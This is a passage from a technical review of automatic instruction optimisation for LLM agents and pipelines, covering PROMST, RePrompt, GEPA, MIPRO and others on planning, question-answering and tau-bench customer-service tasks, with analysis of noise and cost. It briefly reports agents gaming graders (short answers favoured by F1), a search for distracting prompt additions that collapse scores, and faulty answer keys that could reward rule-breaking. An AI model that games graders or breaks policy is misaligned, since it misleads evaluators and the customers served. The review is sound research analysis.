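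The best instructions tended to be long lists of specific rules. One for BoxLift included "Do not repeat agent combinations that have failed in previous attempts." When GPT-4 condensed its list of rules from 326 tokens to 145, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.73. But not every rule in a long list is useful. GPT-4's best instruction for BoxNet2 has 22 numbered rules. Several repeat one another, and one says to include the current state of the grid in the prompt, which is the prompt author's job, not the agent's. The instruction still raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42. Useless rules remain because a score for the whole run can't show that one rule among 22 has no effect.

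The instructions PROMST produced transferred poorly between models. Those optimised for GPT-3.5 raised GPT-4's average only from 0.55 to 0.57, and lowered its Blocksworld score from 0.71 to 0.62. Those optimised for GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5's average from 0.11 to 0.13, far less than instructions optimised for GPT-3.5 did. Anyone who changes the target model may have to run the search again.

The PROMST experiments used models that are now old, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, with Claude 3 Opus and two Mistral models in a smaller test. Blocksworld and Logistics come from PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks on which newer models can do very well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench datasets without special help, although GPT-5.4 did much worse until the researchers added a system that uses a formal planning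 language. PROMST's results are good evidence that specific feedback helps a search when agents often fail, but we can't tell from them how much it would help with a current model.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that testing around 100 candidates is still a large burden, that the predictor typically needs about 100 scored instructions to train on, and that writing the rules is extra work. PROMST also requires a program that can score every run. Such a program is easy to write for boxes on a grid but often difficult to write for real tasks.

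### Travel plans without a final checker

A traveller who asks a chatbot for an itinerary may leave without saying whether it was good. *REPROMPT* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) presents a method for such cases, which improves the instruction using only what happens during the conversations, such as error messages or the agent's comments on its plan.

1. The agent works through a small batch of tasks, receiving feedback and revising its answers along the way.
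2. A second model reads all the conversations and summarises the main recurring problem.
3. An optimiser model proposes several remedies, compares them in words and picks one.
4. It adds the remedy to the instruction's list of steps, or replaces an existing step with it. The task description, output format and examples are meant to stay the same.
5. The process repeats until the instruction stops changing.

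The optimiser model has to avoid advice that fits only one case. If plans often go over budget, for example, the new step should first estimate what a typical trip costs and prioritise the budget only if the plan risks exceeding it. The search needs far fewer runs than PROMST because it never scores competing instructions, but this also means it cannot detect when a plausible remedy makes the agent worse.

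The main test used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent receives information about flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and writes a day-by-day plan. A plan passes only if it meets every requirement, including the budget and commonsense conditions such as a reasonable route. The agent was GPT-4 Turbo with Reflexion. After five rounds of RePrompt on ten tasks, the pass rate rose from 2.78% to 3.89%.

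On 180 tasks, that is a rise from five passing plans to seven. The 180 included the ten training tasks, where passes rose from one to two. The gain on the other 170 tasks was therefore a single plan, which is no evidence of a real improvement in the pass rate.

Partial measures changed more. The share of individual commonsense requirements that the plans met rose from 56% to 80%, partly because the new instruction reminded the agent to check its route. But the share of plans that met all the hard requirements, such as the budget, fell from 34% to 26%. The agent also kept inventing or mixing up flight numbers. The feedback rarely mentioned these errors, so RePrompt never learned to prevent them. According to the paper, the quality of the feedback limits the method's performance.

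More accurate feedback produced a clearer gain in a second test. The task was to describe actions in a formal planning language by stating what must be true before each action and what changes after it. Human experts had marked the errors in one domain, about changing tyres. After one round of optimisation using their notes, errors in a separate household domain fell from 52 to 23. In a third test, on scheduling meetings, RePrompt used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as feedback. The success rate rose from 21% to 26% on 100 problems, nine of which it had also trained on.

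Editing a long instruction also introduced errors. The optimiser model sometimes returned a template with a placeholder where the examples should have been, or changed a capital letter that the program reading the output depended on. The researchers used another model to fill in the templates and reran the step when the format broke.

Miin and Wei (2024), in *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning*, involved a person in the optimisation. They had GPT-4o read TravelPlanner's grading program and turn its rules into an instruction for GPT-4 Turbo. They then studied failed plans and added a worked example, chosen by hand from the hardest training tasks. For comparison, they also wrote an instruction themselves, based on the requirements the original agent missed most often.

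| Study | Instruction | Plans passed, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Koenig and Dilkina | Original, with Reflexion | 5 |
| Chen, Koenig and Dilkina | After five rounds of RePrompt | 7 |
| Miin and Wei | Original | 10 |
| Miin and Wei | Written by GPT-4o from the grading rules | 5 |
| Miin and Wei | The same, plus a hand-picked example | 12 |
| Miin and Wei | Written by hand after studying failures | 23 |

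Miin and Wei describe the rise from 2.78% to 6.67% after the human step as a 139% improvement. The gain is seven plans, which puts the instruction only two plans ahead of the original. The hand-written instruction did much better, which suggests that a person who studies failures can find what an automatic summary of the rules misses. But Miin and Wei also reorganised the travel data into tables, while the original instruction came with the raw data, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

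The paper reports only one pass through the loop and tests only travel planning. It notes that studying failures by hand does not scale, and suggests having another model do it. The procedure also needs access to the grading program, so it wouldn't help when a traveller leaves without giving feedback.

Pass rates on TravelPlanner have since risen sharply. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes an agent that learns from its past runs and stores the lessons as reusable skills, short rules and specialised helper agents. It passed 145 of 180 tasks, or 81%. Removing the rules made no reliable difference, but without the skills it passed 61%. That is still far better than the agents in the table, so most of the progress since 2024 must come from something other than the skills.

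### From acceptable plans to the best one

TravelPlanner checks whether a plan meets its requirements, but not whether it is the cheapest plan that does. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of goal with 281 tasks about trips to American national parks. The agent talks to a simulated user, searches a database of hotels, flights and trail permits with 18 tools, and recommends specific bookings. The user has firm requirements, such as a maximum budget, and something to optimise, such as the price or the number of wish-list items the trip includes.

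Qin and colleagues listed every combination of bookings that met the requirements and ranked them by the user's preferences. They scored each agent on how often its plan was feasible and how often it ranked near the top of the feasible plans, for example in the best 5% or 10%. The leading models found a feasible plan in 70–90% of tasks but a near-optimal one in only 20–60%, even though the users had explicitly asked for the best option.

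Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors in only about 0.5% of its tool calls, and GPT-5 in 1.5%. The main problem was that the agents stopped searching too soon. In one case study, a user wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 checked midweek departures across the whole month. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates without explaining why, then booked hotel nights that didn't match the flights.

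Qin and colleagues' results matter for instruction optimisation, although they did not optimise instructions themselves. A scorer that checks only the firm requirements gives full marks to the first acceptable hotel, so an instruction that makes the agent keep looking scores no higher. Scoring by rank corrects this, but the better instructions will then tend to produce longer runs, which take more compute to test.

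Instructing the model to search more may not be enough. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than 30 different searches, it found a near-optimal plan less often, perhaps because it couldn't keep track of the results or because those tasks were harder. When the researchers let it write programs that called the tools, the share of its plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%. This changed the harness and may have helped in a way that rewording the instruction could not.

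Scores also fell when the user revealed the requirements gradually, since each new one could rule out what the agent had already found.

The ranking is possible because the database is fixed and the goals are easy to measure. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that listing every option would not work on live websites. It would also be difficult for preferences such as comfort. In *Trip+* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, group size and budget, but only 0.39 on comfort and pace. Nearly all of its valid itineraries had problems such as crowded schedules, too little rest or tight connections. An instruction search could address these problems only if a person or another model graded how tiring each trip would be, and those grades would contain errors.

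## Question-answering pipelines made of several model calls

Some questions require facts from two or more documents, and a reader may need the first document to know what to look for next. Developers often handle such questions with a pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of model calls (called modules), each with its own instruction. HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, is a common test. A pipeline takes far fewer steps than the planning agents above, but an optimiser has to improve several instructions at once and may have only the final answer to grade.

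The pipeline that Agrawal and colleagues use for HotpotQA searches Wikipedia with the original question and then makes four model calls:

1. One module summarises what the search found.
2. A query writer reads the question and the summary and writes a new search query.
3. Another module summarises the results of the new search.
4. An answering module writes the final answer.

### Why a wrong answer doesn't show what to change

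Suppose the question is about the population of the Madeira archipelago, and the first search finds an article about one small parish there. If the pipeline answers with the parish's population, the score is zero whichever of the four instructions is responsible. The first summary may have left out that the parish is in Madeira. The query writer may have repeated the original question, so the second search found nothing new. The second summary may have left out the archipelago's population even though it was in the new documents, or the answering module may have received both figures and used the wrong one.

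Trying every combination of instructions is impractical. With ten versions of each of four instructions, there are 10,000 combinations, and testing each on 50 questions would take 500,000 rollouts.

TextGrad, an early method for pipelines, uses a model to criticise the final answer and passes the criticism back through the modules as text. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. By the time the criticism reaches the query writer, it may be too general to identify the missing document. The optimiser may attribute an error to the answering module when that module never received the document it needed, and the module's new instruction then encourages it to guess. Or a mistake by the answering module may lead the optimiser to rewrite a query instruction that was working.

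### MIPRO: learning from combinations

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which optimises each module's instruction together with a set of worked examples. MIPRO generates several options for every module, tries combinations on small batches of tasks, and fits a statistical model to predict the scores of other combinations. It can therefore identify a query instruction that tends to appear in high-scoring combinations without grading the queries themselves. With Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat other methods on five of seven pipelines, by up to 13% in accuracy.

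Agrawal and colleagues mainly compared GEPA with MIPROv2, the later version of MIPRO. MIPROv2 chooses among options using only their scores, whereas GEPA relies on reflection.

### How GEPA searches

A candidate in GEPA is a complete set of instructions, one for each module. GEPA uses one set of tasks to find faults and a validation set to compare candidates. For HotpotQA these contain 150 and 300 questions, with another 300 held out for the final test. The search starts with one candidate and repeats six steps:

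1. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its modules to revise. The modules take turns.
2. Run the whole pipeline on three random questions and record the chosen module's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
3. Collect a score and written feedback for each run. For HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant documents that the pipeline has still not found at each stage.
4. Give all of this to a reflecting model, which rewrites the module's instruction.
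5. Run the revised pipeline on the same three questions, and discard the revision if the average score doesn't rise.
6. If it does rise, add the new candidate to the pool and test it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA revises the modules in turn, so it doesn't decide in advance which one is at fault. The reflecting model looks for faults in the module it is given, and the rerun tests whether the revision improves the final score. Revising a module that already works well usually wastes six rollouts. If the score on the three questions rises by luck, GEPA uses another 300 rollouts for validation. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, variants with 20 full validations instead of GEPA's 30 scored best in seven of ten comparisons, although having several variants gave them more chances to do so.

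The rule for picking a candidate in step 1 is meant to stop the search from getting stuck on one strategy. GEPA considers every candidate that has the top score on at least one validation question, unless another candidate is at least as good on every question and better on some. The remaining candidates form a Pareto set. Suppose there are four questions, and candidate A gets the first three right, B the last two, and C only the third. GEPA drops C because A also gets the third question right and does better on the first two. It keeps B, despite B's lower average, because B gets the fourth question right and A doesn't. A has a top score on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5.

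On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best candidate raised it by 6.1, and keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.1.

GEPA can also merge candidates. If one has a better query instruction and another has a better answering instruction, the merged candidate gets both. The two must share an ancestor, and neither may score below that ancestor. If both changed the same module, GEPA takes the version from the candidate with the higher score.

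The query writer's starting instruction was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." This leaves out that the pipeline has already searched with the original question and that the new query should find something different. The instruction that GEPA produced for GPT-4.1 Mini includes both points, along with a warning against paraphrasing the question and advice to look for related people, places or works mentioned in the summary, with the Madeira population as an example. Part of the improvement therefore came from information that a careful developer could have included at the start.

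### GEPA's results, task by task

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HoVer requires finding all the articles needed to check a claim. In PUPA, the pipeline rewrites a private request so that an outside model can help without learning personal details. In IFBench, the pipeline drafts an answer and then rewrites it to follow the formatting rules. The two mathematics tasks, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, use a single model call.

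The researchers also compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same task and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. They didn't use GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
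| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 in all 12 comparisons and GRPO on five of six tasks. GRPO won on AIME-2025, whose test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA led GRPO by an average of six points with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA had a budget of between 1,839 and 7,051. But they also note that recent projects often train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so GRPO might have done better with a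 larger budget.

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's HotpotQA score by 31 points, more than its gains on the other three multi-call tasks combined. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about one point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two, mainly because the Qwen model's IFBench score fell to 28.2, well below its starting score.

These are single scores without error bars. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four multi-call tasks with three random seeds each. With GPT-5-mini, GEPA again beat MIPROv2 on all four. With Qwen3 8B, its seven-point lead on HotpotQA disappeared (57.3 against 58.3), and on IFBench it finished three points below the starting instructions. Chu and colleagues were promoting their own method, which gave them no obvious reason to favour MIPROv2 over GEPA.

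Reflection can also make a bad instruction worse. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective instruction for school mathematics problems and lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. VISTA, a method that tests several explanations of the failures in parallel and sometimes restarts at random, reached 87.6% starting from the same instruction.

None of the six tasks involved a user who replies or an environment that changes. All the questions came from fixed datasets, and a search query had no effect on the collection it searched. PUPA uses requests from real users, but those users never see the answers. In a separate experiment on writing code for specialised chips, the model received compiler errors between attempts. However, GEPA's instructions were found and scored on the same tasks, so the results don't show how well they would work on new ones. Researchers only later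 tried GEPA on customer service, where the customer replies.

### Do the instructions interact?

MIPRO and TextGrad optimise all of a pipeline's instructions together, which is worth the computation only if the best instruction for one module depends on the instructions of the others. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this dependence in pipelines of two agents, an analyst that processes the task and a writer that uses the analyst's response to produce the final output.

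They generated ten instructions for each agent, with different strategies, tones and structures, and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions. They did this for HotpotQA, news summaries and short programming problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Lite, for a total of 18,000 evaluations. They then split each score into parts:

Yᵢⱼₖ = m + qₖ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Y is the score on question k when the analyst uses instruction i and the writer uses instruction j, and m is the overall average. The effect of the question's difficulty is q, the separate effects of the two instructions are a and b, and e is noise. The interaction, c, is how much a particular pair of instructions raises or lowers the score beyond those separate effects. If c is always zero, a developer can choose the best instruction for each agent separately.

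To test for an interaction, Zhang and colleagues compared the variation between pairs with the variation due to noise. The ratio, F, should be about 1 if there is no interaction and larger if there is one. It was below 1 in all six combinations of model and task. With Haiku on HotpotQA, the task where they had expected the strongest interaction, the interaction accounted for only 0.18% of the variation in scores, while question difficulty accounted for 91%. The best pair scored at most 3.3 points higher than the pair made of the two separately chosen instructions. Some of that gap is luck, because the best pair is the highest of 100 noisy averages.

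The latest abstract of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* attributes this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This training makes a model respond similarly to different phrasings, so the writer's output depends on the facts in the analyst's response and hardly on its style. But some additions to an instruction have large effects. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful ones and found that a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME-2025 score from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model printed the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer.

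We would also expect small interactions if the ten instructions were all reasonably good. Suppose the pipeline succeeds only when both agents succeed, and their chances are independent. If better instructions raise each agent's success rate from 80% to 83%, the pipeline's rate rises by 4.9 percentage points, and the gains from improving each agent alone add up to 4.8. If each rate rises from 50% to 80%, the pipeline gains 39 points, but the separate gains add up to only 30. An instruction that omits what a module is for, such as GEPA's starting instruction for the query writer, could produce the larger interaction.

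The result is evidence against using a joint search on pipelines like these, but not against GEPA's basic procedure, which revises one module at a time. Merging should even work best when improvements add up. Credit assignment remains a problem even without interactions, because a developer still has to find the module with room to improve. On HotpotQA, the writer agent's instruction had the clearest effect with Haiku, but neither agent's instruction had a significant effect with Nova Lite.

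### When optimisation is worth trying

In a second study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether optimising a single agent's instruction helps at all. They compared six methods, including APE, OPRO and a DSPy-style method that collects worked examples. Each method tried about 100 candidates using 20 training questions, and the researchers tested its best candidate on 100 held-out questions. They ran every method three times on each of four tasks.

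With Haiku, 49% of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimised instruction, but results differed widely between tasks. On HelpSteer2, all six methods improved on the starting score of 68.0, and the best gained 6.8 points. On the other three tasks, 12 of the 18 method averages were below their starting scores, and no method gained more than 1.1 points.

On HelpSteer2, the model must grade text against a rubric and return the result as JSON, a format with labelled fields. Haiku can do this but writes ordinary prose unless the instruction asks for JSON, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "can but doesn't". Every method that scored at least 74 found the same structure. The other tasks accept free-form text, which Haiku already writes well, so a search had little to find.

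Other results fit this account. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. GEPA's instruction specified the expected answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues propose a headroom test to check for such an opportunity before paying for a full search. The developer generates 10 to 20 candidate instructions and compares the best one with the starting instruction on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate scores more than two points higher, they recommend optimising. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5.

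The two-point threshold separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but the researchers derived it from those same four tasks, only one of which was a success. It is also small compared with the noise. On 20 pass-or-fail questions with a 70% success rate, the standard error is about ten points, so the best of 20 equally good candidates would often clear the threshold by luck. Graded scores are less noisy, but retesting the winner is still wise.

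Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, describe the underlying problem in terms of variance. For a score R and an instruction p,

Var(R) = Var(E[R | p]) + E[Var(R | p)]

The first term on the right measures how much average scores differ between instructions, and the second measures how much scores vary under the same instruction. Gao and colleagues found that a search succeeds when the first term is large enough and fails when the second dominates.

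Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their pipelines had only two agents and no feedback from the writer to the analyst, that both models were mid-tier, and that 20 training questions may be too few for methods that improve instructions over many rounds. They argue, however, that many developers have no more data. They expect interactions to be more likely in longer pipelines, or when agents share a database, exchange structured data or send work back for revision.

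### Three ways to locate the faulty module

AgentGrad, Optimas and TextResNet try to direct each correction to the right module.

When the pipeline fails, AgentGrad, the method of Chu and colleagues, gives one agent a hint based on the correct answer or the requirements for it. It then reruns that agent and everything after it, and checks whether the final answer is now right. It starts with the last agent and works backwards until a hint corrects the answer. A model then compares that agent's original output with its corrected one and describes how the agent's instruction should change. AgentGrad groups similar corrections so that one new rule can address several failures, and tests each revision before accepting it. The final pipeline runs without hints.

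Across five tasks, hints to single agents fixed 186 of 244 failures, and giving hints to all agents at once fixed only four more. But an agent that can fix a failure didn't necessarily cause it. If the hint contains the correct answer, the answering module might copy it even when the real fault was a missing document. Chu and colleagues say they look for an agent whose correction is enough to fix the failure, and don't claim that this agent caused it.

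Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, train a separate scorer for each module. They run the pipeline up to that module, sample two outputs, and run the rest of the pipeline several times from each. The output that leads to better final scores, y⁺, becomes the preferred one, and the other is y⁻. The scorer r learns to rank them by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the module's input and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Optimas can then test new instructions for a module without running the whole pipeline each time. It accepts a change only if the final score improves on a small validation set, and updates the scorers as the pipeline changes.

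The trained scorers identified the better of two outputs 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that methods relying on a model's judgement of an intermediate step may be unreliable. On HotpotQA, the scorer for the answering module learned to give short answers higher scores, because the final measure, F1, penalises words that are not in the reference answer. The resulting instruction limited the answer's length, so here too the search found a format that the grader rewards.

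TextResNet changes how a pipeline passes criticism between its modules. Each module adds its output to a shared record instead of replacing earlier text, so the evidence remains available. When a module receives criticism, a model separates the faults in that module's own work from the faults in its input, and passes back only the input faults. If the input was fine, the model sends an explicit stop signal. TextResNet then makes the most frequent revisions to the modules that have accumulated the most criticism of their own work.

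| Method | HotpotQA: start | HotpotQA: after | Best competitor in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGrad (GPT-5-mini) | 46.3 | 73.9 | GEPA, 68.3 |
| Optimas | 33.8 | 50.5 | DSPy with MIPRO, 44.9 |
| TextResNet | 33.9 | 46.2 | DSPy with MIPRO, 44.9 |

AgentGrad's scores can't be compared with those of the other two, which use a different pipeline and measure F1. With GPT-5-mini, AgentGrad gained an average of 11.8 points across its five tasks and took 136 minutes, compared with 9.2 points and 337 minutes for GEPA. Optimas beat the best competing method on each of its five tasks, by an average of 11.9% in relative terms, but it also adjusts model weights and settings, so better instructions explain only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for not comparing TextResNet directly with Optimas.

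Identifying which module to correct seems to account for only a small part of the gains on HotpotQA. AgentGrad scored 67.9 without its three additions. Identifying the agent to correct raised this to 69.3, and the other two additions brought it to 73.9. In TextResNet, sending criticism only to the responsible module added one point, compared with 8.5 from choosing which modules to revise most often. Huang and colleagues also tested the attribution directly by giving modules text that belonged to other questions. The answering module's criticism correctly identified its input as the problem in 96% of cases, but a summary about the wrong question is much easier to spot than one that omits a single fact.

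### Why the findings differ

GEPA's large gains and the coin-flip result come from very different experiments. GEPA started from a one-line instruction that left out the query writer's purpose, and its feedback listed the missing documents. None of the six methods in the coin-flip study used such feedback, and three of its four tasks had little room for improvement. GEPA also had 450 questions for optimising its HotpotQA instructions, compared with 20 in the coin-flip study. Its pipeline ran a new document search between modules, so a poor query could leave the answering module without the evidence it needed. Zhang and colleagues describe no search step between their analyst and writer, so a change in style could matter much less there.

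These differences could explain why one study found gains of up to 31 points and the other found mostly none, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Running the 10-by-10 grid on GEPA's pipeline, with some instructions that omit a module's purpose, would show whether interactions are absent there too.

The findings on transfer between models are harder to reconcile. Instructions that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points without further changes. In the coin-flip study, the tasks that benefited from optimisation depended on the model. All six methods improved Haiku on HelpSteer2, but only one improved Nova Lite. PROMST's instructions also transferred poorly. GEPA's rules may transfer because they describe the pipeline rather than one model's behaviour, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

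TextGrad's results are also inconsistent. It raised HotpotQA scores from 38.0 to 62.3 in the GEPA study and from 46.3 to 67.9 in the AgentGrad study, but lowered them from 33.8 to 24.9 in the Optimas study. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the Optimas pipeline, which has five components. The studies also differed in their models, feedback and search budgets, so length may not be the main cause.

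## Booking and customer service: scores that change from run to run

Unlike the question-answering pipelines, a customer-service agent gets much of its input from a customer, who may phrase a request differently or mention details in a different order each time. The same instruction can therefore score differently from run to run, so a search needs many runs to identify the better of two instructions.

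### A flight change in τ-bench

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which came out in 2024, tests agents on this kind of work. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* counts 165 tasks in the original release, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one airline task, a customer wants business class on the outbound flights of a trip and economy class on the way back. The test runs like this:

1. The agent receives a policy document as part of its instruction, with rules on matters such as cancellations, refunds and extra bags.
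2. A second model plays the customer. It has a script that the agent can't see, and it reveals the request in conversation.
3. The agent asks questions and uses tools to look up the reservation, find flights and change the booking.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the state that a correct solution would have produced. The run scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

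*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests agents under uniform conditions, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 failed this task. It told the customer it would upgrade the outbound flights, then put all the flights in business class. In another run, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. An agent that gave up would also have scored zero, so the scores alone give an optimiser no basis for fixing the expensive mistake first.

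*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) estimates that a conversation takes roughly 30 to 50 turns, but the correct solution needs only three tool calls on average. Much of a run therefore goes to working out what the customer wants and what the policy allows.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a phone setting instead of changing it directly. A program builds these tasks from small components, so it can also check the result. In the τ²-bench airline and retail tasks, the agent must leave the database correct and give the customer all the essential information, such as the flight times (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

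### Faulty tasks and current scores

According to the *Benchmark* page for the full set on the leaderboard's website, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults. The *Benchmark* page for the 26 clean tasks describes these faults. Some answer keys contain incorrect passenger details, and some contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. Other tasks are ambiguous, or refer to past dates that make the request impossible.

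These faults add noise, and they can also reward bad instructions. If an answer key requires a forbidden cancellation, a search can raise its score by finding an instruction that makes the agent break the rules. Some faulty tasks can still be passed, because the best agent on the page for the full set scored 58.8%, while only 52% of the tasks in that set are clean.

Sierra, which developed τ-bench, has since corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks with help from users. The version it now maintains has been called τ³-bench since March 2026.

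Scores on the airline tasks have risen considerably. GPT-4o completed about 35% of them in 2024, and GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* airline leaderboard with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. The two figures come from different versions of the test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 80% is also not an upper limit for current models, because GPT-5.1 is no longer among the newest. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to the companies that host models, and it uses the test to compare those companies, not to find the most capable model.

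### Three sources of noise

When a search scores an instruction on a few of these tasks, chance affects the result in three ways. The sample may contain unusually easy or hard tasks. The agent chooses its words and actions partly at random. So does the model that plays the customer, which may volunteer a detail in one run and leave it out in the next. It may even depart from its script. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a simulated customer who asked for a refund when the script required keeping the reservation. (Whether simulated customers behave like real ones is a separate question.)

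Suppose an instruction succeeds in 40% of conversations. If we measure it on ten conversations about ten different tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. A score of 30% or 50% would not be unusual.

Comparing two instructions is harder because both scores are uncertain. With n conversations for each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.24 / n). For a difference of 5 points to equal two standard errors, we need

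n = 2 × 0.24 × (2 / 0.05)² = 768

or about 770 conversations for each instruction. Even then, we would detect a true difference of 5 points only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. Detecting it in 80% of comparisons takes about 1,500 conversations each.

The number of different tasks these conversations cover also matters, because tasks vary widely in difficulty. GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on only 2% of them. The actual figure was about 25%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

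Let pₓ be an instruction's chance of success on task x. If we run m tasks k times each, the variance of the average score is

Var(pₓ) / m + E[pₓ(1 − pₓ)] / (m · k)

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and the second from the agent and the customer together. Suppose the chance of success is 70% on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, which again averages 40%. Then Var(pₓ) is 0.09 and E[pₓ(1 − pₓ)] is 0.15.

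| Tasks | Runs per task | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |

Repeating the same ten tasks soon stops improving the score estimate. A hundred conversations, each on a different task, give a much better estimate than a thousand conversations spread over ten tasks.

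Testing both instructions on the same tasks can also reduce the number of conversations needed. If one instruction is better by the same amount on every task, differences in difficulty cancel out, and the number in this example falls from 768 to 480 for each instruction. But a new rule often helps with some requests and not others, and then the result still depends on which tasks are in the sample.

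### Why the winning instruction looks better than it is

Luck inflates the winning score more when each candidate is scored on fewer conversations. If twenty candidates all have a true success rate of 40% and each is scored on ten conversations, the highest score will average about 69%. With 100 conversations each, it will still average about 49%.

In practice, some candidates are better than others. Suppose their true success rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten conversations each, true differences contribute a variance of 25 and noise contributes 240, so on average only 25 / (25 + 240), or 9%, of a candidate's measured lead is real.

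| Conversations per candidate | Winner's measured score | Winner's true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 70% | about 43% |
| 100 | about 53% | about 47% |

These figures treat the scores as roughly normally distributed. The extra conversations produce a more accurate score and a better choice. A fresh test of the winner corrects only the score, because it can't recover any better candidate the search has already discarded.

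Running the winning instruction again on the same tasks will show whether its score was lucky, but new tasks are needed to find rules that help only with the original ones.

### What the conversations cost

The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists the 2025 cost of running agents once on each of the 50 airline tasks. The last two columns of this table show the cost per conversation, which is that total divided by 50, and the cost of the 1,540 conversations needed to compare two instructions that differ by 5 points.

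| Model | Accuracy | Cost of 50 tasks | Cost per conversation | Cost of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash High | 28% | $0.31 | $0.006 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | $5.43 | $0.11 | $167 |
| o4-mini High | 56% | $11.36 | $0.23 | $350 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 48% | $23.83 | $0.48 | $734 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $180.49 | $3.61 | $5,559 |

Prices change quickly, and the figures leave out caching, a discount for text that a model has already processed. Caching could save a lot here because the agent rereads the policy and the conversation so far at every turn. Even so, the most expensive model in the table cost almost 600 times as much as the cheapest, so the choice of model may determine whether a comparison is affordable.

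Each accuracy figure comes from a single run of the 50 tasks, with a standard error of about 7 points. The differences between the four higher-scoring models in the table could therefore be due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and say the cost limited them to single runs for most evaluations.

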